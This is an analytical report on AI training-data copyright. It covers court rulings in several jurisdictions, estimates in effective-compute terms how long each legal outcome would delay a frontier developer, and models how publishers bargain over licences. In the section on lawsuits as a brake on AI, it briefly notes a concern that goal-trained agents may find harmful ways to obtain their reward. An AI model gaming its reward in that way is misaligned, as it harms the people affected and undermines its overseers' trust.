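The European Union has an opt-out rule instead of a fair use test. Its 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the owner has reserved its rights. For online text, the reservation should be machine-readable. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. According to the Act's preamble, this requirement applies wherever the model was trained.

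In Europe, the restricted share of the web therefore depends on what counts as machine-readable. A German photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures while building a training dataset. The website's terms, written in ordinary English, forbade automated downloading. In December 2025, an appeals court in Hamburg ruled for LAION, finding that software in 2021 couldn't reliably recognize such a sentence as a reservation of rights. If courts decide that current software can read ordinary terms of service, the restricted share in Europe could rise toward one half, which is roughly the share Longpre and colleagues found such terms to cover.

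In November 2025, a Munich court went further than any of the American rulings by holding that a model contains a copy of any lyric it has memorized. The court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright in the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT could repeat in response to simple prompts. It held that the mining exception doesn't cover these copies because storing a lyric goes beyond analysis. The judgment was open to appeal. If higher courts agree, a developer would need to prevent memorization or license the text, even if the owner had never opted out.

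About six days earlier, the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about an image model. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. The judge held that the model wasn't an infringing copy, because it didn't store the photographs. Getty had already dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that any had happened in Britain. British law permits text and data mining only for non-commercial research, but this restriction has little effect on companies that train their models abroad.

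The EU's highest court received its first case on a chatbot in 2025. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, had sued Google over a Gemini answer that summarized one of its articles. The Hungarian court asked whether such an answer makes the article available to the public, and whether training counts as copying that the mining exception allows.

Japan is more permissive. Since 2019, its law has allowed anyone to copy works for data analysis if the purpose isn't to enjoy what the works express, and copyright owners have no general right to opt out. The exception doesn't apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the owner. One example in government guidance is copying a database that its owner already sells for analysis. A Japanese newspaper that sells its archive as training data may therefore have better protection than one that only blocks crawlers.

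A developer that loses a copyright case in New York could train in Japan, but it might still be liable for copies it makes or distributes when it offers the model in other countries.

### How replaceable text affects both sides

If synthetic text can replace an archive, a developer has a weaker excuse for copying the archive. Bibas noted that when earlier courts allowed copying as an intermediate step, the copying was necessary to innovate, for example to learn how to make a program compatible with a game console. Ross had no such need. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* reports Thomson Reuters' argument that Ross could have built its product from the judicial opinions it already had. Alsup made a similar point about Anthropic, which could have bought the books it pirated.

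Meta warned that an adverse ruling would stop the technology. Chhabria answered that if companies expecting to make billions or even trillions of dollars really needed the books, they would find a way to pay for them.

But the copyright owner's case is also weaker when its text can be replaced. Under the fourth fair use factor, a publisher may claim lost licence fees. A developer with a cheap alternative would never have paid much, so the loss is small. Meta's expert reported that adding a single book changed a model's performance by less than 0.06%, which was no more than noise. The same result could help the authors suing Meta, since it suggests that Meta could have left out their books without making its model worse.

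The publishers therefore face a tension like the one between OpenAI's two statements about its need for copyrighted text. They want their articles to be valuable enough to command a fee, but dispensable enough that refusing permission wouldn't harm the public. Either side could cite the experiment by Fan and colleagues, in which removing opted-out sites barely changed a small model's test scores.

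In American courts, replaceability probably hurts copyright owners more than it helps them. Market effect is one of the four fair use factors, while need matters only indirectly, as part of the justification for the use or the amount copied. But the Ross decision is a reason not to rely on this. Ross's own lawyers could have written questions to replace the headnotes, yet Judge Bibas still found harm to a potential market for training data, because he put the burden on Ross to show that no such market existed.

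The balance between owner and developer changes when a judge decides on a remedy. An order to stop using an archive causes little hardship to a developer that can easily replace it, so the hardship test favors the owner. But if the owner has lost only a small fee, money can compensate it, which counts against an injunction. A newspaper whose reports exist nowhere else has a stronger claim to a fee, but the developer can also argue more convincingly that it needed them.

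Making synthetic text from restricted articles doesn't remove the legal problem. To rephrase an article, a developer first has to copy it and give it to a model, and that copy needs permission or a legal defense. A rewrite that keeps only the facts would probably not itself infringe, because copyright doesn't protect facts, but one that follows a novel's plot scene by scene might. Generating text from permitted sources avoids both problems.

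## How long would each legal outcome delay a frontier developer?

A developer that loses a court case could lose money, text or working time. These losses are easier to compare if we convert each into a delay, meaning how much later the developer's next model reaches a given level of ability.

The conversion uses effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for the efficiency of methods and data. Under the definition in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a new method that reaches the same ability with half the computing power doubles effective compute. Suppose a developer's effective compute grows g-fold each year, and a restriction leaves it with a share m of what it would otherwise have had. Growth makes up for the loss after d years, when m × g^d = 1, so

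delay in years = ln(1/m) / ln(g)

If effective compute grows fourfold a year, a developer that loses 10% of its effective compute falls about four weeks behind, and one that loses half falls six months behind.

### How fast effective compute grows

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that efficiency improves twofold to sixfold a year, so effective compute may be growing 10- to 30-fold a year.

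The efficiency figure is very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates only 2.1-fold and attributes 88% of the improvement to methods that help more at larger scale. If that is right, a developer that loses compute also loses some efficiency, and the delay is longer than the formula gives.

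Compute may also be growing more slowly than it used to. The largest training run with a public estimate was about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for Grok 4 in July 2025. By September 2026, the record was about 9.4 × 10²⁶, for GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data. The record therefore grew only about 1.7-fold a year, though many of the newest leading models have no estimate. If efficiency triples each year, effective compute would still grow about fivefold, so fivefold is a reasonable middle value.

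The table shows how much the choice of rate matters. The lowest rate, 2.5-fold a year, is the growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips reported in Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, and it includes no gain in efficiency.

| Annual growth | Lose 10% | Lose half | Lose 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 6 weeks | 9 months | 30 months |
| 5-fold | 3 weeks | 5 months | 17 months |
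| 15-fold | 2 weeks | 3 months | 10 months |

The formula treats ability as a single quantity, so it gives almost no delay for a model that has lost all its knowledge of one town's politics. It also assumes a single loss, after which growth continues as before. If a shortage of text lowered growth from 5-fold to 4.5-fold a year, the delay would be about 11 weeks after three years and would keep increasing. Finally, the formula covers one developer. If a rival is only a month behind, even a long delay for the leader sets the frontier back by a month at most.

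### The delays compared

These are rough estimates for fivefold growth. The reasoning behind each follows.

| Outcome | Effective compute left | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Training is fair use, but blocks remain | At least 93% | Up to 2 weeks |
| Minimum damages, taken from one year's compute budget | 88% | 4 weeks |
| The next model must leave out the publishers' works | Over 99.9% | A few hours |
| The developer must also retrain an existing model at once | 50% to 80% | 7 weeks to 5 months |
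| Major countries ban all unlicensed text | 6% to 67% | 3 to 21 months |

### If training is fair use

A final ruling that training is fair use would let developers keep using the text they have, but it may take a while. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), Judge Stein was expected to decide within months whether all or part of the *Times* case should go to trial in 2027.

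Publishers could still block crawlers in this case, so developers would face the same delay as they do now. According to the Chinchilla formula, a developer that loses 8% of its text needs a model with 7% more parameters to make up for it, and that model takes about 7% more compute to run. Counting all of that extra compute as lost gives an upper limit of 16 days on the delay. Rewriting other pages would probably shorten the delay.

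Publishers who lost in court would have more reason to put their text behind logins and paywalls. If half of all text became unavailable this way, a model with twice as many parameters could reach the same predicted loss for about the same training cost, but would cost twice as much to run.

### If developers have to pay

The New York Times seeks "billions of dollars in statutory and actual damages" in its *Third Amended Complaint* (2026). The publishers' experts say that OpenAI trained on 6.3 million of the asserted works. Statutory damages for that many works would range from about $4.7 billion, at the statutory minimum of $750 each, to $945 billion, at the maximum of $150,000 each for willful infringement.

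Total statutory damages depend heavily on what counts as a work, because the Copyright Act allows one award per work and treats all the parts of a compilation as a single work. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI disputes the publishers' count of one work per article, as well as who owns millions of the articles and whether the owners registered them.

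In music cases, the appeals court in New York allowed one award per album in 2010, because the owner had issued the songs together, and separate awards in 2016 for songs that the owners had also sold individually. By the same reasoning, a judge might count a 2023 web article separately but treat everything in a 1954 newspaper as one work. Two thirds of the *Times* articles at issue date from before 1981, when they could only have come out in print.

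The *Times* articles run from 1928 to 2024, a period of about 35,000 daily issues. Counting by issue would cut the number of *Times* works from 6 million to about 35,000.

| Works counted | At $750 | At $30,000 | At $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 million articles, all publishers | $4.7 billion | $189 billion | $945 billion |
| 35,000 issues, *Times* only | $26 million | $1 billion | $5 billion |

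Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If a developer with the same budget took $4.7 billion out of one year's spending, it would have 88% left, which means a delay of about four weeks. An award of $189 billion would equal nearly five years of spending at the $40 billion rate.

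*In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States's Greatest Hurdle* (Hwang and Levine, 2025) calls the lawsuits an "existential threat" and says the potential penalties would bankrupt many AI developers. Awards of $30,000 per article could do that, but the minimum award would not bankrupt a company of Anthropic's size. If a developer did go bankrupt, its creditors would sell its chips and models, and the buyer could continue the work.

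Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is the best real test so far. The company's compute spending was $433 million in 2023 and has grown about fourfold a year, which implies roughly $7 billion in 2025. The settlement equaled about a fifth of that, which would have meant a delay of eight weeks if all the money had come from the compute budget. But Anthropic's compute spending kept growing, so investors and customers probably covered much of the cost.

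Licences would cost less than large damages, and developers already buy some. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says over 20 publications have become its partners, including *The Atlantic* and News Corp titles. EFF put the market for licensing training data at $2.5 billion before the *Ross* appeal. If one developer with a $40 billion compute budget paid all of that in a year, it would fall about two weeks behind. A fixed annual fee would cause less delay each year as compute spending grew.

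The news publishers similarly argue in a court filing that licence fees are small compared with what developers spend, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026). That is probably true of licences for news, but having to pay could still slow a developer much more than losing the articles would.

### If a court orders retraining

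The news plaintiffs' 10.8 million works would make up about 0.07% of a 15-trillion-token training run. If losing that text is as bad as losing the same share of effective compute, leaving it out delays a developer by about four hours. Publishers argue that their text is worth more than its share of the tokens. If it is worth ten times as much, the delay is a day and a half, and if it is worth a hundred times as much, 16 days.

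Both sides have made claims in court that suggest a small effect. The publishers say the defendants' own experts admit the models didn't need news to generalize, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). PayAuthors also reports that OpenAI says it filtered the publishers' domains out of its Common Crawl data with a blocklist. If that filter worked, an order to exclude those websites would change little, although copies on other sites would still be hard to find.

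Most of the delay would come from repeating training runs. Because training compute grows quickly, a year-old model took about a fifth as much as the next one will. Retraining the old model would leave a developer 80% of its compute budget for the new one and put it about seven weeks behind. Repeating a run as large as the next one would use half the budget and cause a five-month delay. A judge could avoid nearly all of this delay by letting the developer use its current model until the next one is ready.

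An order to withdraw a model immediately would do more damage, because the developer would lose the income that pays for its chips. The US Department of Justice argues against such an order in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in support of OpenAI's fair use defense. The department says a court may order only what is necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief, and that a few reproduced passages wouldn't justify withdrawing a whole product. Judge Stein doesn't have to accept that view, but the usual test for an injunction also makes immediate withdrawal unlikely.

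### If major countries ban all unlicensed text

For a ban to apply in every major country, the Supreme Court would have to reject fair use for training, and Japan and other countries with permissive laws would have to change them. The resulting delay is still worth estimating, because it is the longest that copyright could cause.

Developers would have about 2 trillion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text, plus whatever they could buy. According to the formulas for repetition and model size, a developer could make up for the small amount of text by training on it four times and doubling the size of its model. This would match the predicted loss from training on 15 trillion distinct tokens, but would take about 11% more training compute, which is a delay of about three weeks. The larger model would also cost twice as much to run.

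The quality of permitted text is a bigger problem. In Nezhurina and colleagues' comparison, a small model scored 7 points lower when trained on Comma's permitted text than on filtered web text, while 3.3 times as much training on web text added only 3 points. If further increases kept adding points at that rate, making up 7 points would take about 17 times as much compute, or 21 months of growth in compute. MixtureVitae, which combines mostly permitted text with synthetic text, was only 1 point behind filtered web text, a delay of about three months.

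Both figures come from small models, and a strict ban might prohibit some of what is in MixtureVitae. A frontier developer would have more money for synthetic text than MixtureVitae's compilers did, but it would be trying to match much better models. The true delay could easily fall outside this range.

Buying licences for everything else would be very difficult. At about 1,750 tokens per page, 15 trillion tokens come from about 8.6 billion web pages. Even if finding and paying each owner cost only a dollar per page, the total would be $8.6 billion, and many owners would never answer. Hwang and Levine call licensing on this scale a "practical impossibility" even for the largest companies. They are right about the whole web, but a developer could buy licences from a few hundred large publishers and forums.

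A ban would delay developers less if they could keep the models they have already trained. Those models could write new text from permitted sources, so the delay would depend partly on whether developers could legally train on that synthetic text.

### Would synthetic text escape an order?

Copyright covers derivative works, such as translations and abridgments, as well as exact copies. A rewrite that follows an article sentence by sentence, changing only the words, could count as a derivative work. Ross trained only on memos written from Westlaw's headnotes, but still lost because many of the questions in the memos were too close to the headnotes.

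A rewrite that keeps only the facts is much safer. OpenAI's brief gives the example of the Dow reaching 54,744 on August 5, 2026. The *Times* can own its reporter's account of that day's trading but not the number. A developer could turn a thousand market reports into a table of dates and prices that contains none of the reporters' writing. Making the table would still require copying the reports, so a developer ordered not to copy them would need another source for the prices.

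Synthetic text is a harder case when the teacher model that wrote it learned from infringing copies. Suppose a developer trained a model on pirated textbooks and then had it write a new chapter on photosynthesis. If the chapter doesn't resemble any of the textbooks, the copyright holders would have trouble showing that it infringes, even if the original copying was unlawful. According to EFF, the judge in *Kadrey* dismissed as "nonsensical" the claim that Meta's models were themselves infringing derivative works. The Munich ruling on song lyrics supports the opposite view for text that a model has memorized. A chapter that repeated a page of one textbook could infringe in any jurisdiction.

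A court that ordered a developer to destroy such a model would have to decide whether the order also covered the synthetic text the model had already generated. If it did not, the developer could train a replacement on that text and keep much of what the first model had learned. Copyright owners would therefore ask the court to include the text, and the developer would reply that most of it does not copy their work. None of the main American rulings on AI training has settled this question.

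Even if the judge agreed with the owners, a developer could replace rephrased text quickly. DatologyAI made about 8 trillion tokens for Trinity Large. At the speed Niklaus and colleagues reported, generating that many would take roughly 240,000 chip-hours, or ten days on a thousand chips, and cost about $730,000. The developer would need a small, lawfully trained model to do the rewriting, and it could train one on permitted text.

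Tracing everything else that came from the old model would take longer. Developers use models to filter web pages, grade answers and write training exercises, and they may not have recorded which model they used for each task. An order covering all of these uses could force a developer to rebuild much of its training data, not just the rephrased part.

An order against one developer doesn't normally bind others. If a court told Meta to destroy a Llama model, thousands of other people would still have copies of it, and a rival could keep using its own training text.

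### Small firms and foreign rivals

In its September 2026 statement, the US Department of Justice argued that requiring licences would hurt competition because perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford them. It also warned that American developers would fall behind rivals in countries that don't consistently respect American copyright. The department took no position on whether licensing is financially or logistically feasible.

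A fixed fee delays a small company more than a large one. Suppose a publisher charges every developer $50 million a year for its archive. A startup with a $100 million compute budget would spend half of it on the fee and fall five months behind, while a developer with Anthropic's budget would fall about seven hours behind.

But the startup could skip the archive and spend the money on compute, because leaving out one publisher's articles would barely affect its model. The department's argument is much stronger if a court requires licences for nearly all text. Then a large company could buy access to forums, books and journals, while a small one would have to rely on permitted and synthetic text. Even then, compute would be a bigger barrier to entry at the frontier than licensing, because a developer already has to spend tens of billions of dollars on it.

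Damages threaten small developers more than licence fees do, because the statutory minimum doesn't depend on company size. An award of $4.7 billion would delay a leading developer by a few weeks and put almost any startup out of business. Small developers that publish their training data, as many researchers want them to, are also easier to sue than large ones that keep it secret.

Whether a ruling would let foreign rivals overtake American developers depends on how severe it is. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If that sevenfold difference carried over to training runs, the American lead would equal about 15 months of growth. A two-week delay from licence fees or a four-week delay from minimum damages wouldn't overturn that lead, but a 21-month delay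 from a ban that applied only in America would.

National totals are only a rough guide, because most chips aren't used to train frontier models and companies can rent chips abroad. Still, based on these totals, the department's warning seems much more plausible for a broad ban than for paid licences.

Hwang and Levine think China already has an advantage in data, noting that DeepSeek reported using Anna's Archive, a pirate library, for one of its models. Chinese rules from 2023 require AI services to respect intellectual property, but exempt models that aren't open to the public in China. In practice, the difference between Chinese and American developers has been smaller than this suggests, since Anthropic and Meta also downloaded pirated books. Rijo reports that Levine's employer, the Foundation for American Innovation, has filed a brief supporting OpenAI.

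Publishers reject the national security argument. Kint (2026) argues in *AI’s promise does not justify using any means to build it* that companies able to pay for data centers, electricity and engineers can also pay for premium content. Kint runs a publishers' trade association, so he has an obvious interest. Developers' spending on compute does suggest that they could afford news licences, but not that they could license everything on the web.

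A ruling would probably slow a new frontier developer more than an established one. The newcomer has no private crawl from before websites began blocking crawlers, fewer users whose conversations it can train on, and less money for settlements. The established developer has more legal exposure from past copying, but it also has more ways to replace the text.

### Lawsuits as a deliberate brake

Some people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have wanted copyright lawsuits to slow its development. In 2022, they began discussing whether to pay for artists' suits against AI companies, hoping for a precedent that would force developers to license their training data. Campaigners later planned to sue first over data, then over harmful uses of AI and environmental damage from data centers.

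Supporters of using copyright lawsuits to slow AI argue mainly that the law already exists. A court can issue an order without a new statute or treaty, and the plaintiffs only have to prove a specific harm, not that AI might one day be catastrophic. Supporters say the delay would give safety researchers more time. They compare the strategy to that of environmental groups that sued one coal plant after another over whatever violations they could find. A group that cares about the climate can support neighbors who object to a plant because it would spoil their view, since either objection could stop the plant.

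The comparison is weaker for text because a developer that can't use one archive can train on other pages the same day. A coal company that can't build on one site has to find another, which is slow and expensive. A successful copyright suit may also end with a payment, which would satisfy an author who wants to be paid but wouldn't stop the training.

Critics of the strategy also say that it could speed AI up by making developers work harder on synthetic data. If a restriction reduced a developer's effective compute by 10%, a new method that raised efficiency by 11% would offset the reduction, and the developer could keep using the method after the restriction ended. Kang and colleagues' small models reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when a third of their web text was rephrased.

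There is little evidence that lawsuits caused the move to synthetic text. Microsoft's early phi models and TinyStories came out in 2023, before the *Times* sued, and the aim of both projects was better training text. Developers would have had good reasons to continue that work without legal pressure. The suits may have made it more urgent, but nobody has measured by how much.

Another objection is that restricting access to human text could make AI more dangerous, even if it slowed it slightly, by pushing developers toward reinforcement learning. Some critics consider a model that predicts text safer than an agent trained to achieve goals, because the agent may find harmful ways to get its reward. But developers have moved heavily into reinforcement learning anyway, mainly because it works, so lawsuits probably explain little of the shift.

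Lawsuits can also set precedents that help developers, as the authors' case against Meta did. Anyone using the courts to slow AI development would need to bring well-prepared cases in several countries and win rulings broad enough to cover ordinary web pages as well as books and news.

Litigation is also slow. The *Times* sued in December 2023 and had no ruling on fair use almost three years later. If effective compute grows fivefold a year, it increases 125-fold in three years. A judgment that then cut it by 10% would set the developer back 24 days.

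## What should rights holders do if their text can be replaced?

An AI developer that can easily replace an archive won't pay much for it, however good the writing is or however much it cost. The price depends on how much worse off the developer would be without a deal. A simple bargaining model helps show when an owner should sell, sue or wait.

### A small bargaining model

Let V be what the archive adds to the value of the developer's model, and S the cost of the best substitute. Let L be the damages that the developer expects to pay for past copying and could avoid by making a deal. The most it will pay is then

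highest price = min(V, S) + L

where "min" means the lower of the two. Suppose a recipe archive would earn a developer $5 million, but equally good recipes are available elsewhere for $1 million. The developer will pay at most $1 million. If it has already copied the archive and has a one-in-ten chance of having to pay $20 million in damages, settling that claim is worth another $2 million, so the ceiling rises to $3 million.

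Developers can also copy text without permission instead of licensing it. The drawbacks for them are the damages they expect to pay for the new copying and the work of getting around any blocks. A final ruling that training is fair use would nearly eliminate both for text on the open web, and developers would then have little reason to pay to train on it.

The owner also has a lowest acceptable price, equal to what it would lose by agreeing. A newspaper loses almost nothing by letting a developer train on its articles from 1954. But if a chatbot can use today's articles in its answers, fewer people may visit the paper's website. Davies and Guaglione report that, in Microsoft's records, the Copilot chatbot's click-through rates to the *Times* and the Daily News group's sites were 83% to 93% lower than those of the Bing search engine.

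### What one newspaper could charge

The *Times* articles at issue in the OpenAI case come to about 6 billion tokens, or 0.04% of a 15-trillion-token training run. If they are worth no more than average text, they are worth about $16 million a year to a developer that spends $40 billion a year on computing power. If they are worth ten times as much, V is $160 million a year.

But S is much lower. At the speed Niklaus and colleagues reported, a small model could rewrite other pages into 6 billion tokens of text for about $540. That would provide as much text, but not the particular facts in the old articles. To get those facts, a developer could buy the newspaper on paper or microfilm and scan it, as Anthropic did with books. At an assumed $100 for each of about 35,000 daily issues, that would cost about $3.5 million. The developer would therefore pay no more than that for the text, even if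 it were worth $160 million.

The legal claim could be worth far more. The table assumes a 25% chance that a developer loses in court and has to pay the statutory minimum of $750 per work.

| Developer's situation | For the text | To settle the claim | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never copied the archive | $3.5 million | None | $3.5 million |
| Copied it, and the court counts each daily issue as a work | $3.5 million | $6.6 million | $10 million |
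| Copied it, and the court counts each article as a work | $3.5 million | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion |

In the last case, nearly all of the price is for past copying. The owner can collect that part only once from each developer, and not at all from a new company that has never used the archive.

The publishers have some evidence that their text is valuable to developers. According to Davies and Guaglione, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company's models are "excellent at news". But a model could get good at news by training on many kinds of text. The publishers have also argued in court that the models didn't need news to generalise, which weakens their case for a high price.

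### All the newspapers together

A developer can replace one newspaper with another, but not if all of them refuse to sell. Suppose ten newspapers cover the same national news, any one of them can supply all of it, and that coverage is worth $100 million a year to a developer. Each paper also has exclusive stories worth $2 million. A developer that already has nine of the papers gains only $2 million by adding the tenth, so the tenth can charge no more than that. If every paper negotiates separately from this position, they get at most $20 million in total. If they negotiate as a group, they can withhold news worth $120 million and charge up to $12 million each.

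The group would also have to compete with substitutes. If the developer could get the national news from broadcasters, press agencies and government websites for $40 million, refusing the group's offer would mean spending that much and losing exclusive stories worth $20 million to it. The group could then charge at most $60 million, still three times what its members would get separately.

Rights holders who sell as a group usually do it through collective licensing. They authorise one organisation to negotiate for them, sell a blanket licence to everything they own, and divide the money by an agreed rule. Radio stations license music this way, so they don't have to negotiate with every songwriter. Collective licensing would also save AI developers much of the cost of finding and paying millions of owners. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl,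 Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) support collective bargaining by data creators. They note that a blanket licence can pay writers without tracing each answer to its sources, but that writers who want to build a reputation also need credit for their work.

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from fixing prices, so newspapers that want to set prices jointly may need an exemption or a carefully designed licensing body. The two largest American music-licensing societies have operated under court-supervised agreements since 1941.

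A group of newspapers also has trouble staying together. The first of the ten to sell offers the national news as well as its own exclusive stories, worth $102 million in total, while each later seller adds only $2 million. Each paper is therefore tempted to sell first, and the developer can get them to undercut one another. A paper that expects to get $2 million for selling later would accept $3 million to go first, and a rival would then accept $2.5 million. Competition could push the price of the first licence down to little more than $2 million, even though it gives the developer $102 million worth of news.

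A boycott can fail if even a few publishers don't join. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri et al., 2026) studied coverage of the war between Iran and the United States in the summer of 2026 and found that an average of 22.4 publishers carried each news fact cited in AI answers. If each publisher has a 90% chance of joining a boycott, the chance that all 22 publishers of a fact join is about 10%. Each would need about a 99% chance of joining for the boycott to withhold four fifths of such facts. But 27.2% of the cited facts and comments each came from a single publisher, which could withhold them on its own.

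### What developers have paid

The known deals show that some owners can charge a lot, but they rarely include a separate price for training. The table compares some of the best-known deals. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) gives the figures for News Corp and the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith, and *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes the Associated Press deal. The rest of the table comes from company announcements and press reports at the time.

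| Owner | Buyer and year | Payment | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | OpenAI, 2023 | Not disclosed | Training on part of the news archive |
| Axel Springer | OpenAI, 2023 | Reportedly tens of millions of euros | Training, and summaries of current articles in ChatGPT |
| News Corp | OpenAI, 2024 | Over $250 million for five years, partly in credits | Archive and current articles, including display in answers |
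| Dotdash Meredith | OpenAI, 2024 | At least $16 million a year, plus a variable payment | Magazine and website archives |
| Reddit | Google, 2024 | Reportedly about $60 million a year | Training, and live access to posts |
| Taylor & Francis | Microsoft, 2024 | Over $10 million at first, then yearly payments | Academic books and journals |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft, 2024 | Reportedly $5,000 a book for three years, half of it for the author | Training on selected nonfiction |
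| *New York Times* | Amazon, 2025 | Reportedly $20 million to $25 million a year | Training, and summaries and excerpts in products such as Alexa |

News Corp gets about $50 million a year from OpenAI, and the *Times* gets less than half that from Amazon. Both amounts are well above the estimated $3.5 million cost of replacing the *Times* archive, but the deals also cover current articles and the right to show them to users. OpenAI may also have paid News Corp partly to avoid a lawsuit.

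Material can be cheap when the buyer mainly wants volume. *The Economics of AI Training Data* reports that the image library Freepik licensed about 200 million stock images for about $6 million, or two to four cents each. At three cents each, the six million *Times* articles would bring in about $180,000. Amazon pays over a hundred times that every year, so it is probably buying more than a large quantity of old text.

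HarperCollins received $5,000 per book in a deal from November 2024, before Judge Alsup ruled that scanning purchased books for training was lawful. A developer could now buy and scan a book for perhaps $20. If higher courts agree with Alsup, publishers will find it hard to get $5,000 for an ordinary older book that anyone can buy.

Training on an author's books may be worth more when the aim is to imitate that author, because other books are a poor substitute. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports that further training a model to do this cost a median of about $78, and generating 100,000 words cost another $3. The total is about 0.3% of the $25,000 a professional writer would charge, and readers preferred the model's text. But copyright doesn't protect a style, so an author may have trouble charging for its use.

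Recent schemes tend to pay for use instead of paying a fixed sum for an archive. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a marketplace that pays publishers according to how much value their content delivers. Mobius and colleagues list the Associated Press, Condé Nast, Vox Media and USA Today Co. among its first partners. The bargaining model would predict this shift, since old text is easy to replace and developers need current articles every day for their chatbots. But the shift may also reflect developers' reluctance to pay for archives they have already copied while courts decide whether they must.

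### Selling now, suing or holding out

An old archive is likely to lose value as substitutes improve. A developer has little reason to pay more for it than the cheapest substitute costs, and rewriting, scanning and training methods are getting cheaper or better. If the cost of replacing an archive halved every year, an archive that sells for $8 million today would sell for $1 million in three years. The owner can't make up for the loss by adding new articles, because the archive covers a past period.

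Current reporting should keep its value better, because nobody can generate news of future events from existing text. A single story still loses value within hours, once other outlets repeat its facts, which copyright doesn't protect. A newspaper can instead sell early and reliable access to a continuing supply of stories.

Most rights holders should sell training rights to their old archives fairly soon, to several developers if possible, and sell current reporting separately on short contracts. A five-year contract that covers both at a fixed price could leave them with too little for new work if chatbots become the main way people get news. They should also keep their claims over past copying unless the developer pays for them separately.

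Holding out makes sense if the courts are likely to strengthen the owner's legal position. Suppose a developer offers $10 million for an archive today. The archive would sell for $30 million if the courts rule that training requires a license, and for $1 million if they don't. Waiting brings in more on average if the chance of a favorable ruling is above 31%. But if better substitutes halve the $30 million price during the appeals, that chance has to be above 64%.

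A newspaper could still charge for fast access to paywalled articles if a court ruled that both training and retrieval were fair use. PPC Land therefore goes too far in arguing that such a ruling would destroy publishers' bargaining position. It also argues that the opposite ruling would set a minimum price for the whole industry, but a newspaper that won couldn't make a developer buy text that the developer could replace for less.

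Suing is a realistic choice mainly for large owners or groups. A small newspaper with 5,000 registered works might win $3.75 million at the statutory minimum, less than a fifth of what the *Times* has already spent on its case. Owners can share the cost in a class action, as authors did against Anthropic. Owners generally have three years to bring an American copyright claim, so those who wait to see how the *Times* case ends could lose the right to sue.

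### The publishers' case for fighting

In his June 2026 speech to news executives, *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*, Sulzberger argues that publishers have been too passive and divided. He wants them to insist on their rights because, he argues, unenforced rights will disappear. He accepts licensing but urges publishers to ask whether the payment is close to fair and whether they keep a say in how the developer uses their work. He also wants them to act together and press for laws requiring bots to identify themselves and AI companies to disclose what they use.

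Sulzberger doubts that licences will make up for the readers and revenue that publishers lose to AI products. He estimates from the few reported deals that payments to the people and companies that create the data are less than 0.5% of private American investment in AI. Many smaller news organisations have received no offer.

The *Times* is also willing to sell. PPC Land's *New York Times has sued three AI companies, CEO Kopit Levien says* (2026) describes three conditions set by Meredith Kopit Levien, the newspaper's chief executive. A deal must fit a growing and sustainable business, leave the publisher in control of how its work may be used, and pay a fair price. A single payment for unlimited use of everything would fail at least the second condition.

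Kopit Levien said the company spent close to $2 billion in a year to produce about half a million articles, photographs, videos and other works (Sulzberger said over $2 billion). That is an average of about $4,000 each. The news plaintiffs put the cost of a million AI-written articles at $6,800, which is less than a cent each.

The AI-written articles cost so little because they involve no reporting, such as phoning a witness, checking a document or sending a photographer to Ukraine. The $4,000 average shows how much the *Times* needs to earn from all its customers, not what a developer will pay. A developer that can get the same facts from another website for $10 won't pay $4,000 just because the original reporting was expensive.

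Still, the bargaining model supports part of Sulzberger's argument. A developer that has already copied an archive may pay far more to avoid damages than it would for the text, and a publisher that never enforces its rights gives up that leverage. A win for the *Times* would strengthen every other publisher's position, so each has a reason to let somebody else pay for the lawsuit. But a loss on appeal would make it cheaper for developers to copy any publisher's archive, so they all share the risk too.

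### What blocking costs a publisher

A publisher can also hold out by blocking AI crawlers. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2026) studied how blocking affects traffic at 30 large news sites, 24 of which eventually blocked at least one AI crawler. Because the sites started blocking at different times, mostly in the second half of 2023, Zhao and Berman could compare the change in visits to a site after it blocked with the change at sites that hadn't blocked, a method called difference-in-differences.

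For example, if visits to a blocking site fall by 10% while visits to similar sites that haven't blocked fall by 3%, the estimated effect of blocking is a drop of about 7%. The comparison removes changes that affect every site, such as a quiet month for news. This assumes that visits to both groups would have followed the same trend without the block.

Zhao and Berman estimate that blocking reduced weekly visits by about 7% within six weeks. They got similar results from three sources of traffic data.

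| Source of traffic data | Estimated change in visits | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore, a panel of American households | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

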